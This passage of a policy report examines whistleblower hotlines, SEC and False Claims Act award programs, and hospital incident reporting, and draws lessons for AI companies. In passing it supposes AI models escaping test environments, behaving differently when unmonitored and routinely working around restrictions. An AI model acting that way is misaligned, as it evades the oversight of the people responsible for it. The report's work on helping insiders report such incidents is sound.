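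Estimating the risk of retaliation would require surveying everyone who had made a report, including those who never complained about how they were treated afterward. Even then, the answers would measure what reporters believe, and a reporter may mistake an unrelated poor performance review for retaliation.

### Why some companies hear more than others

NAVEX's figures come from organizations that pay for its services, so they leave out employers that have no hotline or run a neglected one of their own. The report also excludes clients that received fewer than ten reports in the year. A company with 500 employees can therefore appear only if it received at least 2 reports per 100 employees, while one with 100,000 employees can appear with a rate of 0.01. This must account for some of the high median of 3.27 among organizations with fewer than 2,500 employees. NAVEX also has a commercial interest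 in the idea that heavy use of a hotline is a good sign.

A survey by Australia's company regulator avoids some of these problems. For REP 827, ASIC (2025) sent a questionnaire to companies chosen mostly at random within quotas for industry, size and type. The 134 companies that replied had received 8,095 reports through their whistleblower channels in the year to June 2025. Their median reporting rate was 0.22 per 100 employees, less than a seventh of NAVEX's. Thirty of the companies received no reports, including six with more than 2,500 employees.

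The silent companies explain only part of the difference. Without them, the Australian median would be between 0.26 and 0.50, still far below 1.65. Different definitions probably explain much of the rest, since ASIC asked about designated whistleblower channels, while many NAVEX clients log every complaint that reaches a manager. ASIC makes the gap look wider by quoting a NAVEX median of 2.21 for 2024, which matches NAVEX's figure for clients that log reports from all sources. The median for all clients that year was 1.57.

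Among companies with 5,000 or more employees, ASIC found a median reporting rate of 0.45 where staff could report through a dedicated web page and 0.25 where they couldn't. The median was 0.45 at companies of that size that regularly repeated their hotline training, compared with 0.19 at those that trained only new staff and 0.05 at those with no training. It was 0.59 where the company had asked employees in the past year for their views on the hotline or on speaking up, and 0.25 where it had not.

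These differences are large, but ASIC goes too far when it says the training figures show that informed and confident employees are more likely to speak up. A company that takes reporting seriously will probably do several of these things at once, and its managers may also treat whistleblowers better. Some of the groups are also tiny, since only about 11 of the 134 companies (8%) offered no training. ASIC did not check the answers.

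Companies that let an outside firm receive reports had higher reporting rates, but the difference almost disappeared once ASIC controlled for the reporting channels each company offered. An AI company may therefore get more reports by offering an easy-to-use web page than by having an outside firm receive them. Insiders making a serious accusation against senior management could still care a lot about who reads it.

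Companies with a smaller share of anonymous reports tended to have higher reporting rates. The median rate was 0.75 where at most a quarter of reports were anonymous, and 0.49 where more than three quarters were. Each group had only about ten companies, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that staff who trust a channel use it more and are more willing to give their names. A company that wants more named reports would do better to earn that trust than to forbid anonymity.

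Faster investigations may also miss real problems. The four companies that averaged under three weeks per investigation confirmed 15% of reports, while the slower groups confirmed between 26% and 33%. Four companies are too few to settle the matter, but the difference is a reason to be careful about setting one short deadline for everything. An AI company could require a decision within hours on whether to pause a model, and still give investigators weeks to find out why it misbehaved.

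### Testing whether hotlines work

*Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) sent invented concerns to nearly 250 large American companies to test what happens when somebody tries to report, which questionnaires and client data can't show. An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), gives more detail and explains why companies might have a hotline that exists only on paper. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to have an anonymous way to report accounting problems. Federal sentencing guidelines also let courts cut a convicted company's fine by up to 95% if it had an effective compliance program, which usually includes a hotline.

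Soltes drew 250 companies at random from 685 in two stock indexes of large and medium-sized firms, then called their telephone lines and followed their web links. The next step was to send four concerns through web forms, or by email where there was no form, in random order over two months:

- A city council member wants to use the company's parking lot for a child's school, and may later vote on the company's zoning.
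- A supervisor is holding back invoices.
- A photograph shows a coworker at a neo-Nazi rally.
- A manager gives a client's work to staff who drink with the client, which excludes an employee who does not drink for religious reasons.

Each message ended by asking what to do, so that a working hotline would have to reply. Soltes checked for answers after two weeks.

Soltes was able to test hotlines at 231 companies and found at least one obstacle to submitting a report at 49 of them, about one in five. Most obstacles were on the web, such as dead pages and links to a hotline vendor's general site that offered no way to reach the right company. Two telephone lines were disconnected. Some failures were more serious because they compromised anonymity. One company's "anonymous" email address accepted messages only from identifiable company accounts. At another company, an employee first told Soltes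 he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report.

Most companies answered the messages that got through. Across the four concerns, with 152 to 164 companies for each, 10% of messages either got no reply within two weeks or had their case closed without a response. The first reply took 4.7 days on average. Soltes concluded that the common criticism of companies for ignoring their hotlines is exaggerated.

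The answers themselves were less reassuring. The 46 companies that gave a definite answer about the parking lot without asking for more information split almost evenly between yes and no. One saw a chance to be "a good steward to the community", while another said its bribery and lobbying policies specifically forbade it. If compliance offices disagree this much about a parking lot, an AI company shouldn't expect its compliance office to judge without help whether a model's odd behavior in a test is harmless.

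Soltes also read each company's code of conduct and found that 33 companies (13%) discouraged anonymity, for example by urging people to give their names when they report. These companies tended to have more recent regulatory violations and more of the features that predict weak financial controls. They may want names so they can investigate faster, but they also have the most to lose when people don't report.

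The test has clear limits. Large companies probably have better hotlines than small ones, and the messages were polite questions that accused nobody powerful. Soltes also did not answer when companies asked for details, so the test covered only the first reply, and a hotline that passed could still fail later. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company, whose team found more than seven hotline calls over two years that would have exposed a theft scheme if anyone had investigated them properly. The scheme cost the company more than $100,000, and the manager thought acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

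An outside body could run the same kind of test on AI companies cheaply. It could arrange with each company to send test messages on unannounced dates during the year, then measure how long someone with technical knowledge takes to reply. Wording the messages as questions, as Soltes did, would keep a company from halting a training run over an invented emergency. Sending several related messages from different accounts would also show whether anyone connects them, which nobody at ADT did.

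### What companies gain from hearing more

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly studies how employers discover fraud by their own staff. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. Tips exposed 43% of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Employees' tips therefore exposed more than a fifth of the frauds. Tips also exposed 43% of the frauds in the previous edition, *Occupational Fraud 2024* (ACFE, 2024), more than three times the share for the next most common method.

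Insiders clearly matter for finding deliberate and hidden wrongdoing. But the study includes only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show what share of all frauds are caught. The typical case had lasted 12 months before detection, which would be too long for an AI company with a model that was already out of control.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined whether companies that receive more internal reports get into less trouble later. They analyzed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the data came from NAVEX and covered about 15 years, so this study is also biased toward NAVEX's customers.

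Companies that used their hotlines more had fewer lawsuits in the following year. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that an increase of one standard deviation in use went with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits and 9.1% less paid in settlements. (A standard deviation measures how much companies typically differ from the average.) The difference in lawsuits is modest, about two fewer for a company with 50 pending. The link was stronger over three years. Busier hotlines also went with fewer and smaller government fines, according to the magazine Internal Auditor.

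Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, say that more reports indicate an effort by management to get ahead of problems. That may well be true, but the correlation between more reports and fewer lawsuits doesn't establish it, because good management could produce both on its own. If well-run companies got three reports per 100 employees and faced eight lawsuits each, while badly run ones got one report per 100 employees and faced twelve, the companies with more reports would have fewer lawsuits even if nobody ever read the reports. The study gives some reason to worry about this, because companies with weak governance, weak financial controls or rapid growth used their hotlines less.

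There is also a bias in the other direction, because a company with more wrongdoing should get both more reports and more lawsuits, which would make busy hotlines look bad. Stubben and Welch instead found that more reports went with fewer lawsuits. This is fairly strong evidence against treating a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company, but weaker evidence that a company could cut its lawsuits by collecting more reports. Many executives seem not to have accepted even the first point. In an article republished by NAVEX, the two researchers write that many leadership teams had told compliance officers or others that their "goal" was zero reports, which a company can easily reach by not telling staff that the hotline exists.

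Lawsuits would be a poor measure for an AI company, since the accidents that matter most are rare and may never reach a court. A better test would be for the company to train a randomly chosen half of its technical teams to report near misses, and train the other half three months later. In the meantime, it could use log searches to compare the two groups' capture rates. Because the teams were chosen at random, a large difference would be good evidence that the training had caused it.

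## Paid tips in finance and health care

A company hotline depends on the company wanting to know about wrongdoing, and it may not want to when the wrongdoing is profitable. In the United States, insiders can also report outside the company, sometimes for a financial award. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays for tips about violations of securities law. The False Claims Act lets private people sue anyone who cheats the federal government and keep a share of the money recovered, most of which comes from health care cases. Both programs have run long enough to provide evidence on whether awards bring out warnings that would otherwise stay inside a company.

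### How the SEC program works

Congress set up the SEC program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Anyone can send a tip, even if they don't work for the company concerned. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) lists investors, competitors and market observers among the outsiders who can qualify. *Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023) reports that in March 2022 the SEC awarded $14 million to Carson Block, an investor who bets on falling share prices.

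People can report to the SEC anonymously, but to be eligible for an award they must file through a lawyer, and they must identify themselves before the SEC pays. A successful tip can therefore start as an anonymous report and end as a confidential one. SEC investigators can also send follow-up questions to the lawyer, whereas most people who report anonymously to corporate hotlines never log back in to answer any.

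Attorneys, accountants and market specialists in the SEC's Office of Market Intelligence triage tips. A separate Office of the Whistleblower answers questions by telephone and handles award claims. This division seems sensible because the people who judge a tip's urgency don't also have to think about what it might cost.

Getting paid takes several more steps:

1. The tipster volunteers original information before the SEC asks them about the subject.
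2. The information leads to a successful case in which the SEC obtains sanctions of more than $1 million.
3. The SEC posts a notice of the case on its website, and anyone who thinks their tip helped has 90 days to apply.
4. Lawyers in the whistleblower office ask the investigators what the tip contributed. They recommend an outcome to a review group, which issues a preliminary decision.
5. The applicant can ask for reconsideration. A proposed final decision then goes to the SEC's commissioners and takes effect if none of them asks for a review within 30 days. Someone whose claim fails can appeal to a federal court.

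The award is 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects, which may be much less than the penalty it announced. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who identified key witnesses and saved the staff a lot of time, but received no payment with the final order because the SEC had collected nothing by then. If the maximum award would be $5 million or less and the tipster did nothing wrong, the SEC starts from the full 30%, so a tipster whose case brings in $10 million would normally receive $3 million.

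In larger cases, the SEC weighs how important the information was and how much the person helped afterward. It may pay more to people who used their company's internal channel, and less to people who delayed reporting, took part in the misconduct or interfered with an internal investigation. In fiscal 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had participated in or profited from the misconduct.

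This kind of award requires a fine, so it is a poor fit for most AI accidents. If an engineer reports that a model got out of its test environment and the company fixes the fault the same day, there is probably no penalty to share. The same is true when a reported danger doesn't involve breaking any law. An AI insider could earn an SEC award only if the company had broken securities law, for instance by lying to investors about its safety testing.

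Awards also depend on how hard the regulator pursues fines. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, down from $8.2 billion two years earlier, although more than half of the earlier total came from a single cryptocurrency fraud. An insider who reports today can't know how hard the agency will be pursuing fines when the case ends.

### Tips received and awards paid

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Two people sent about 12,000 of them, and had sent over 14,000 the year before.

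| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips from the two repeat filers | Awards to individuals | Awards per 1,000 tips | Awards per 1,000 tips, without the repeat filers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12,300 | Not published | 103 | 8.4 | Unknown |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | 47 | 1.9 | At least 4.3 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | 48 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

In 2025 there was one award for about every 560 tips, or every 310 without the repeat filers. The share of tips that were true could be higher, because awards come years after the tips that earned them and the number of tips has grown quickly. The SEC received only 5,282 tips in fiscal 2018, according to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018*. The 48 awards of 2025 would come to about nine per 1,000 of that year's tips. A correct tip can also lead to a penalty below $1 million, or to none.

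Outsiders can't calculate what share of SEC tips are substantiated. Platt, a law professor, complains that the SEC has never disclosed how often its triage office refers tips for further investigation. The law forbids the agency to reveal information that could identify a whistleblower, but it is hard to see how a yearly total of referrals could identify anyone.

A few repeat filers can flood a hotline that is open to the public. Two people sent 44% of the year's tips to the SEC, which can at least recognize them and handle their messages together. If the recipient of a web form had no way to connect messages from the same sender, the same tips would have looked like 12,000 separate reports.

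Total SEC whistleblower award money fell from more than $255 million in 2024 to just over $60 million in 2025. Smoak (2026) reported in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that it then rose to more than $158 million in 2026, across 65 awards. A few very large awards cause much of this variation. Two people shared about $98 million in 2024, and Wang (2026) reported in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* that three people had received nearly 90% of the money awarded by early August 2026.

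Most people who apply for SEC whistleblower awards get nothing. In its final orders in fiscal 2025, the SEC denied awards to 275 people, nearly six for every person who received one. It then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Some of these applicants had no real connection to the case, but an insider with good evidence still can't count on being paid.

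Tipsters who do win an award may wait a long time for it. In the Los Angeles Times' *SEC payouts to whistleblowers plummet despite record surge in tips* (2023), Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for whistleblowers, complained that they wait years even after the SEC has sanctioned the company. The agency's accounts fit his complaint. It paid out about $170 million in fiscal 2025 but granted only about $60 million in new awards, so at least $110 million must have gone to people whose awards dated from earlier years. Platt estimates that as much as a quarter of award money goes to lawyers and other intermediaries.

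About 62% of recipients of SEC whistleblower awards in fiscal 2024 were insiders, the SEC's term for current and former employees, contractors and some others. The law firm Jackson Lewis reported that the share was about 60% in fiscal 2021, and that over three quarters of those insiders had either raised their concerns inside the company or knew that people there were already aware of the violations. Insiders who had done so or knew this made up at least 45% of all recipients that year.

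This is some evidence against the concern that awards draw employees away from internal channels. But the figure covers only people whose tips succeeded, and it combines those who spoke up internally with those who only knew that the company was aware of the problem. The SEC stopped publishing the figure in fiscal 2022 and left it out again in 2024 and 2025.

Awards can even support internal channels. In July 2024 the SEC gave more than $37 million to someone whose persistent complaints inside the company had led it to investigate itself and report the misconduct. Under a rule like this, an employee who goes to the company first can still qualify for an award.

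### Private lawsuits under the False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union army, and greatly strengthened it in 1986. Under this law, a whistleblower files a lawsuit on the government's behalf and gives the evidence to the Justice Department. The court keeps the suit secret for at least 60 days, and often for years, while the department investigates and decides whether to join.

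If the department joins and the suit succeeds, the whistleblower usually gets 15% to 25% of the proceeds. If it declines, the whistleblower can pursue the suit alone and receive 25% to 30% if it succeeds. A losing defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A hospital that overbilled Medicare by $2 million would owe at least $6 million, and a whistleblower with a 20% share would receive at least $1.2 million.

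According to the Justice Department, whistleblowers filed 979 of these suits in fiscal 2024. Settlements and judgments under the act came to more than $2.9 billion that year, including about $1.7 billion from health care. Hospitals, drug companies and insurers receive large sums from government health programs, and their staff can see when the bills are wrong.

The period of secrecy gives investigators time to gather evidence before the company can hide it, though the company may continue the conduct in the meantime. That may be tolerable for overbilling, since the government can claim the money back later, but it would be a bad rule for a model that is already behaving dangerously. An external hotline for AI needs a way to tell the company about the danger quickly without revealing who reported it.

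For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 people whose suits against drug manufacturers had settled between 2001 and 2009. Of the 22 who were insiders, 18 had first tried to fix the problem within the company, by talking to their superiors, filing a complaint or both. Managers told them the practice was legal, dismissed the complaint or ordered them to do as they were told.

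All 26 whistleblowers said the prospect of an award had not motivated them. They cited integrity, public safety, justice and fear of taking the blame if the fraud came out. People who have received large sums have a reason to play down the money, but their account is more believable because only six had set out to use the False Claims Act. The others came to it after consulting a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or after family or friends encouraged them to sue.

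The award may still have mattered because it gave lawyers a reason to take the cases. A lawyer who expects a share of the proceeds can work for years without charging a client who has just lost a job.

The whistleblowers' shares ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of about $3 million. A majority thought the money small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. Thirteen reported health problems that they linked to stress, and some described divorce, long unemployment or the loss of their savings. All of their cases ended in settlements. People whose suits failed may have suffered similar harm and received no money.

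### Do awards bring in more reports, and better ones?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had revealed them. Employees revealed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The share revealed by employees was 41% in health care, where False Claims Act awards were a realistic prospect, compared with 14% in other industries.

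The three researchers took this large gap as a sign that money matters, but health care differs in other ways. Bills leave records, and a nurse or sales representative can often recognize a false one without seeing the company's accounts. The percentages also imply that only about one case in nine came from health care, so the 41% is probably based on around twenty frauds.

A better test would vary the award within the same kind of case. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Perez-Cavazos, 2021) came closer by using federal appeals court rulings that had raised or lowered whistleblowers' financial incentive to sue under the False Claims Act. Where the incentive was stronger, people filed more suits. The government also investigated suits for longer, joined a larger share of them and settled a larger share.

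If bigger awards had mainly attracted opportunists, the government should have joined a smaller share of the suits. The finding is the best evidence here that awards can bring in more reports without lowering their quality. The evidence has an important limit, because a False Claims Act suit almost always needs a lawyer, and lawyers who get paid only if they win have a strong reason to turn weak cases away, while anyone can fill in the SEC's form alone. This is probably one reason two people could send the SEC 12,000 tips in a year while the whole country produced fewer than a thousand of these lawsuits.

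Designers of a paid AI hotline would have to choose between these approaches. Requiring a lawyer would screen out many low-quality reports, but it would also delay urgent ones and discourage people who aren't sure that what they saw matters. One compromise would be to accept every report directly and require a lawyer only for people who later claim an award.

### False reports and deliberate delay

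Britain's financial regulators considered paying whistleblowers and advised against it in a 2014 note to Parliament. They saw no evidence that awards would bring more or better disclosures, and worried that money would encourage malicious reports and undermine internal channels. Nyrerod and Spagnolo (2021) reviewed such objections in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* and found little support for most of them in evidence from American reward programs. They found no sign that deliberately false reports had become a serious problem in those programs.

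The payment rules help explain this. Someone who invents an accusation gets paid only if the government proves it and collects a large penalty, which is very unlikely if nothing happened. Anyone seeking an SEC award must also swear to the information under penalty of perjury.

Speculative tips are different, because their senders may honestly believe them and lose little by trying. The $60 million awarded in 2025 averages $4,000 for each of the 15,000 tips that did not come from the repeat filers. A weak tip is worth far less than the average, but it may still be worth the hour it takes to write. These tips mostly use up the agency's staff time. To limit this, the SEC can permanently bar people who file three frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. But the rule covers only award claims, so it does not stop someone who sends thousands of tips and never asks for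 an award.

A more worrying problem for safety is that a percentage award can pay people to wait. Suppose a hospital overbills the government by $1 million a month and the whistleblower expects a 20% share. Because the hospital owes triple damages, each month of silence adds $600,000 to the award. The False Claims Act also discourages waiting, because it generally blocks later suits over the same fraud, so an employee who waits may lose the whole award to a colleague who files first. The SEC's penalty for unreasonable delay has a similar purpose.

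With AI accidents, the incentive to wait could be much more dangerous because the harm may be irreversible. An early warning should earn a larger award than the same information after an accident, but an award based on a percentage of the damage does the opposite. An award that starts at a fixed sum and shrinks with each week of avoidable delay would favor early warnings, and it would work even if the danger led to no fine. Someone would still have to decide how serious the averted danger was, which is open to dispute and harder than counting the money in a settlement.

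### Whether money displaces conscience

Another objection is that offering money might make reporting look greedy to engineers who would have warned the public anyway out of a sense of duty, or to their colleagues.

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants played employees who could report law-breaking that benefited their firm and harmed people outside it. The researchers varied whether reporting brought a financial reward and whether other participants could express approval or disapproval of the decision. Rewards made participants significantly more likely to report, and did not substantially weaken the effect of expecting others' judgment.

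The experiment also showed that the prospect of public judgment encouraged reporting when the public was more aware of the harm the fraud had done, and discouraged it when the public was less aware. Many AI dangers are ones the public is less aware of. An employee who reports that a model behaves differently when it detects no monitoring may struggle to explain the harm to a neighbor, or even to a colleague in sales. That employee would gain more from confidentiality than someone who exposes a poisoned water supply.

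In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to workplace misconduct under different legal rules, including rewards, protection from retaliation, a duty to report and fines for silence. Money made the most difference when people did not find the misconduct especially offensive. When the misconduct provoked strong moral feelings, a reward added little and could be counterproductive, especially if it was small.

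The two studies are compatible, though neither observed anyone putting a career at risk. Butler and colleagues paid real money in a low-stakes game, and Feldman and Lobel asked about realistic but hypothetical situations. Together they suggest that a small payment is the worst choice for a hotline, since it may insult people who would report out of duty and is far too little to compensate anyone for losing a job. An AI company that wants to thank staff for reporting near misses would probably do better with public credit, for those who want it, than with a $500 gift card.

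Even a large award is weak compensation for someone still deciding whether to report. Suppose an AI employee expects a 10% chance of a $3 million award and a 50% chance of losing $1 million in pay and equity. The expected award is $300,000, and the expected loss is $500,000. Awards may still persuade some people who are close to reporting, and they help those who have already lost their jobs, but protection from retaliation would help this employee more than a somewhat larger award.

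### Legal protection in finance

Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, which owns data centers, claimed that the company fired him after he told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. He had not told the SEC. In February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so Somers could not use it.

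Employees who report only inside a listed company still have the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but its terms are less generous.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Dodd-Frank Act (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Protects someone who reports only inside the company | Yes | No |
| First step after retaliation | Complaint to the US labor department | Lawsuit in federal court |
| Time limit | 180 days | Usually six years |
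| Lost pay | The amount lost, with interest | Double the amount lost |

The ruling gives employees a reason to report to the SEC before they tell their employer, or at the same time. The SEC received 17% more tips in fiscal 2018 than the year before, and thought the ruling may have contributed. Tips had grown by an average of about 8% a year between 2012 and 2017, but one year of faster growth isn't enough to tell how much the ruling contributed. Senators Chuck Grassley and Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill in March 2023 to extend the stronger protection to people who report only internally, according to JD Supra.

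This case matters for lawmakers writing AI rules because most insiders report to their company first. A law that protects them only after they have gone to the government leaves them unprotected when the company learns who they are. Companies also have reason to dislike such a law, since a well-advised employee will contact the regulator before giving the company a chance to fix the problem.

Legal protection can also be hard to use. Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints. Labor Department investigators found for the employee in 3.6% of cases, and employees who appealed to the department's judges won 6.5% of the time. Many lost without a ruling on whether the company had retaliated, for example because they had missed the filing deadline, then only 90 days, or because the law did not cover their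 employer.

These figures don't show that more than nine in ten complaints lacked merit, or that retaliation went unpunished in all of them. Some employees reached settlements, which can include money, and settlements remained much more common than rulings for the employee in later years. But an insider would be unwise to rely on winning when deciding whether to speak up. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that in 82% of cases where the employee's name was known, the employee said they had lost their job, left under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

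By September 2024, the SEC had brought 32 cases over attempts to stop people from reporting, compared with five over retaliation. J.P. Morgan Securities, for example, paid $18 million over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative. Seven other companies paid more than $3 million in total, partly for making employees give up their right to whistleblower awards. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI over similar terms in its staff agreements.

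These cases are easier to prove than retaliation because the contract is in writing. A frontier AI regulator could require companies to submit their standard employment and exit agreements every year, and strike out unlawful clauses before any employee has something to report.

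## Incident reporting in hospitals

Awards and fraud suits pay only when someone has broken the law. Most hospital accidents, such as a wrong dose, an infected surgical wound or a patient's fall, involve no crime or fraud. Hospitals ask staff to report these events so they can prevent similar ones. Hospital reporting is therefore the closest large-scale comparison for an AI company that wants engineers to report accidents and near misses.

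The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, encouraged incident reporting in its 1999 report *To Err Is Human*, using aviation as one of its models. Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older Americans, must track the harm their care causes, and they often use incident reports to do it.

### From the ward to a change in practice

A report usually begins when a nurse notices something wrong during ordinary care or a routine check. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, reproduces a typical one, about a patient who fell in a bathroom. Staff logged the fall five minutes after it happened. The form covers the time, the place, the witnesses, the injury, the patient's mental state and whether equipment or medication played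 a part.

The hospital's software then alerts the relevant staff or stores the report for the safety team, which reads new reports daily or at the end of each shift. If the team thinks an event deserves investigation, a short clinical review usually follows. The safety team or the head of the department goes through the event with the staff involved and asks, for example, whether a mislabeled drug or a poor handover between shifts contributed. Some events get a root-cause analysis, a more structured search for the errors behind the harm. Hospitals also review similar reports together for common causes. If they find a weakness in their routines, they can change a policy or the way staff work.

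Of the 40 reports the inspectors followed at 34 hospitals, five led to a change in policy or practice, three of them after the hospital had reviewed several events together. Hospitals investigated 28 of the events but not the other 12, because those seemed isolated. Staff had entered 11 of the reports in a system belonging to one department, such as an infection log, and in most of these cases the central safety team learned of the event only from a later summary. The team learned of one pressure ulcer (a wound from lying too long in one position) at the end of the month.

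A hospital with good mattresses and a strict routine for turning patients will still see some pressure ulcers, so a low rate of change isn't necessarily a failure. But a nurse who filed eight reports could expect to see about one change. AI companies that keep separate records of security alerts, failed evaluations and training faults risk the same delay that affected the pressure ulcer report.

### How much harm the reports capture

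The 2012 study is especially useful because the inspectors started from patients' records, which exist whether or not anyone files a report. They worked in four steps:

1. They drew a random sample of 780 Medicare patients from nearly a million who had left hospital in October 2008.
2. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of harm, and the inspectors added patients who had returned to hospital within 30 days. This left 420 cases.
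3. Doctors read those records and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. They classed 128 as serious and 174 as temporary harm that needed treatment.
4. The inspectors asked the 195 hospitals concerned whether their incident reporting systems held each event. They got answers about 293 events from 189 hospitals.

All 189 hospitals had a reporting system, but those systems recorded only 40 of the 293 events (14%). Staff had reported just 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood thinners.

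The true rate may be somewhat higher, because two years had passed and some hospitals may have lost records or hesitated to release them. The doctors also counted complications that nobody could have prevented, so 14% is not the share of mistakes that staff admitted. The figure is still low for a well-known system in a profession with a strong duty of care.

The inspectors asked administrators why staff had not reported the other events.

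| Administrators' explanation | Share of all 293 events |
|---|---|
| Staff commonly report this kind of event, but did not this time | 25% |
| No perceptible error caused the harm | 12% |
| The harm was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| There was little harm, or staff put it right | 11% |
| The event was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| Such events happen often | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
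| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| No reason given | 2% |

Administrators thought staff had not recognized the events below the top row as something to report. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. Falls are a frequent subject of safety campaigns. Even if staff had also reported everything in the top row, the capture rate would have reached only 38%.

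Engineers who watch models work around restrictions every week may similarly stop seeing this behavior as an incident. A company could counter this by listing concrete examples on the reporting form. None of the 34 hospitals where the inspectors held interviews had a list of events that staff must report, and the inspectors recommended that federal agencies write one.

### The follow-up in 2025

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 events they answered questions about (35%) and missed 49%. The inspectors couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured the remaining 16%, so the capture rate was between 35% and 51%.

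| | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events with an answer from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
| Events captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| What counted as capture | An entry in an incident reporting system | An entry in an incident reporting or other surveillance system |
| Events investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
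| Events that led to improvements | 5 | 11 |

The two studies behind this apparently large improvement counted different things. Hospitals had most often found the 2018 events by reviewing medical records (54% of captured events) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Much of the gain may therefore have come from hospitals searching for harm, with little change in how often staff reported it. That would support routine log searches at AI companies but would be poor evidence that people become more willing to report over time.

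Hospitals still missed events mainly because staff did not regard them as harm. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, this was the reason for 46% of the missed events, and in another 20% staff couldn't distinguish the harm from the patient's underlying disease. Hospitals also used different definitions, so an event that staff had to report at one hospital might not count at another. The inspectors again asked federal agencies to agree on common definitions. The agencies accepted the recommendation but had not carried it out when the inspectors last updated its status.

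Hospitals did not always tell the authorities about harm events they had recognized. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, but they had reported only five. Two of the unreported events had contributed to patients' deaths. Some hospitals had misunderstood the criteria, for example by wrongly deciding that a patient already had an infection on arrival. A law that makes AI companies report serious incidents could fail in the same way if a company wrongly decides that the law doesn't cover what happened.

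AI companies could copy the inspectors' method by screening a random sample of model runs with software, having experts review the suspicious ones, and checking which of the confirmed events staff had reported. The sample would need to be fairly large. If a company found 30 events and staff had reported four of them, it would estimate that staff report 13% of events, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 31%. Counting minor events as well as serious ones would narrow that range, but the company would also need to check whether staff report both kinds at similar rates.

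### Nurses and doctors

Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the 2012 study. At a Japanese hospital that receives over 10,000 reports a year, doctors filed about 8% of them, according to *Significance of incident reports by medical doctors for organizational transparency*. These shares exaggerate the difference in willingness to report, because hospitals employ more nurses than doctors, and nurses spend more time at the bedside.

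*Medical Error Reporting among healthcare workers in a Kenyan tertiary level hospital* surveyed 247 staff who had encountered an error in the previous two years. Among nurses, 73% had used the official form, compared with 24% of doctors. But 64% of the doctors had told someone informally, in conversation or in unofficial notes. The hospital's safety team can't connect these informal accounts with similar ones from other wards.

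Interviews in *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* suggest that colleagues expect nurses to take the lead in reporting and that doctors often take a smaller role. Research scientists at an AI company could similarly mention a problem in a chat channel and leave the form to an on-call engineer. A button that turns a chat message into a report would suit them better than another form. The company should also compare reports with headcount in each role, because a hotline can receive many reports even if one profession hardly uses it.

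### Why skilled staff stay silent

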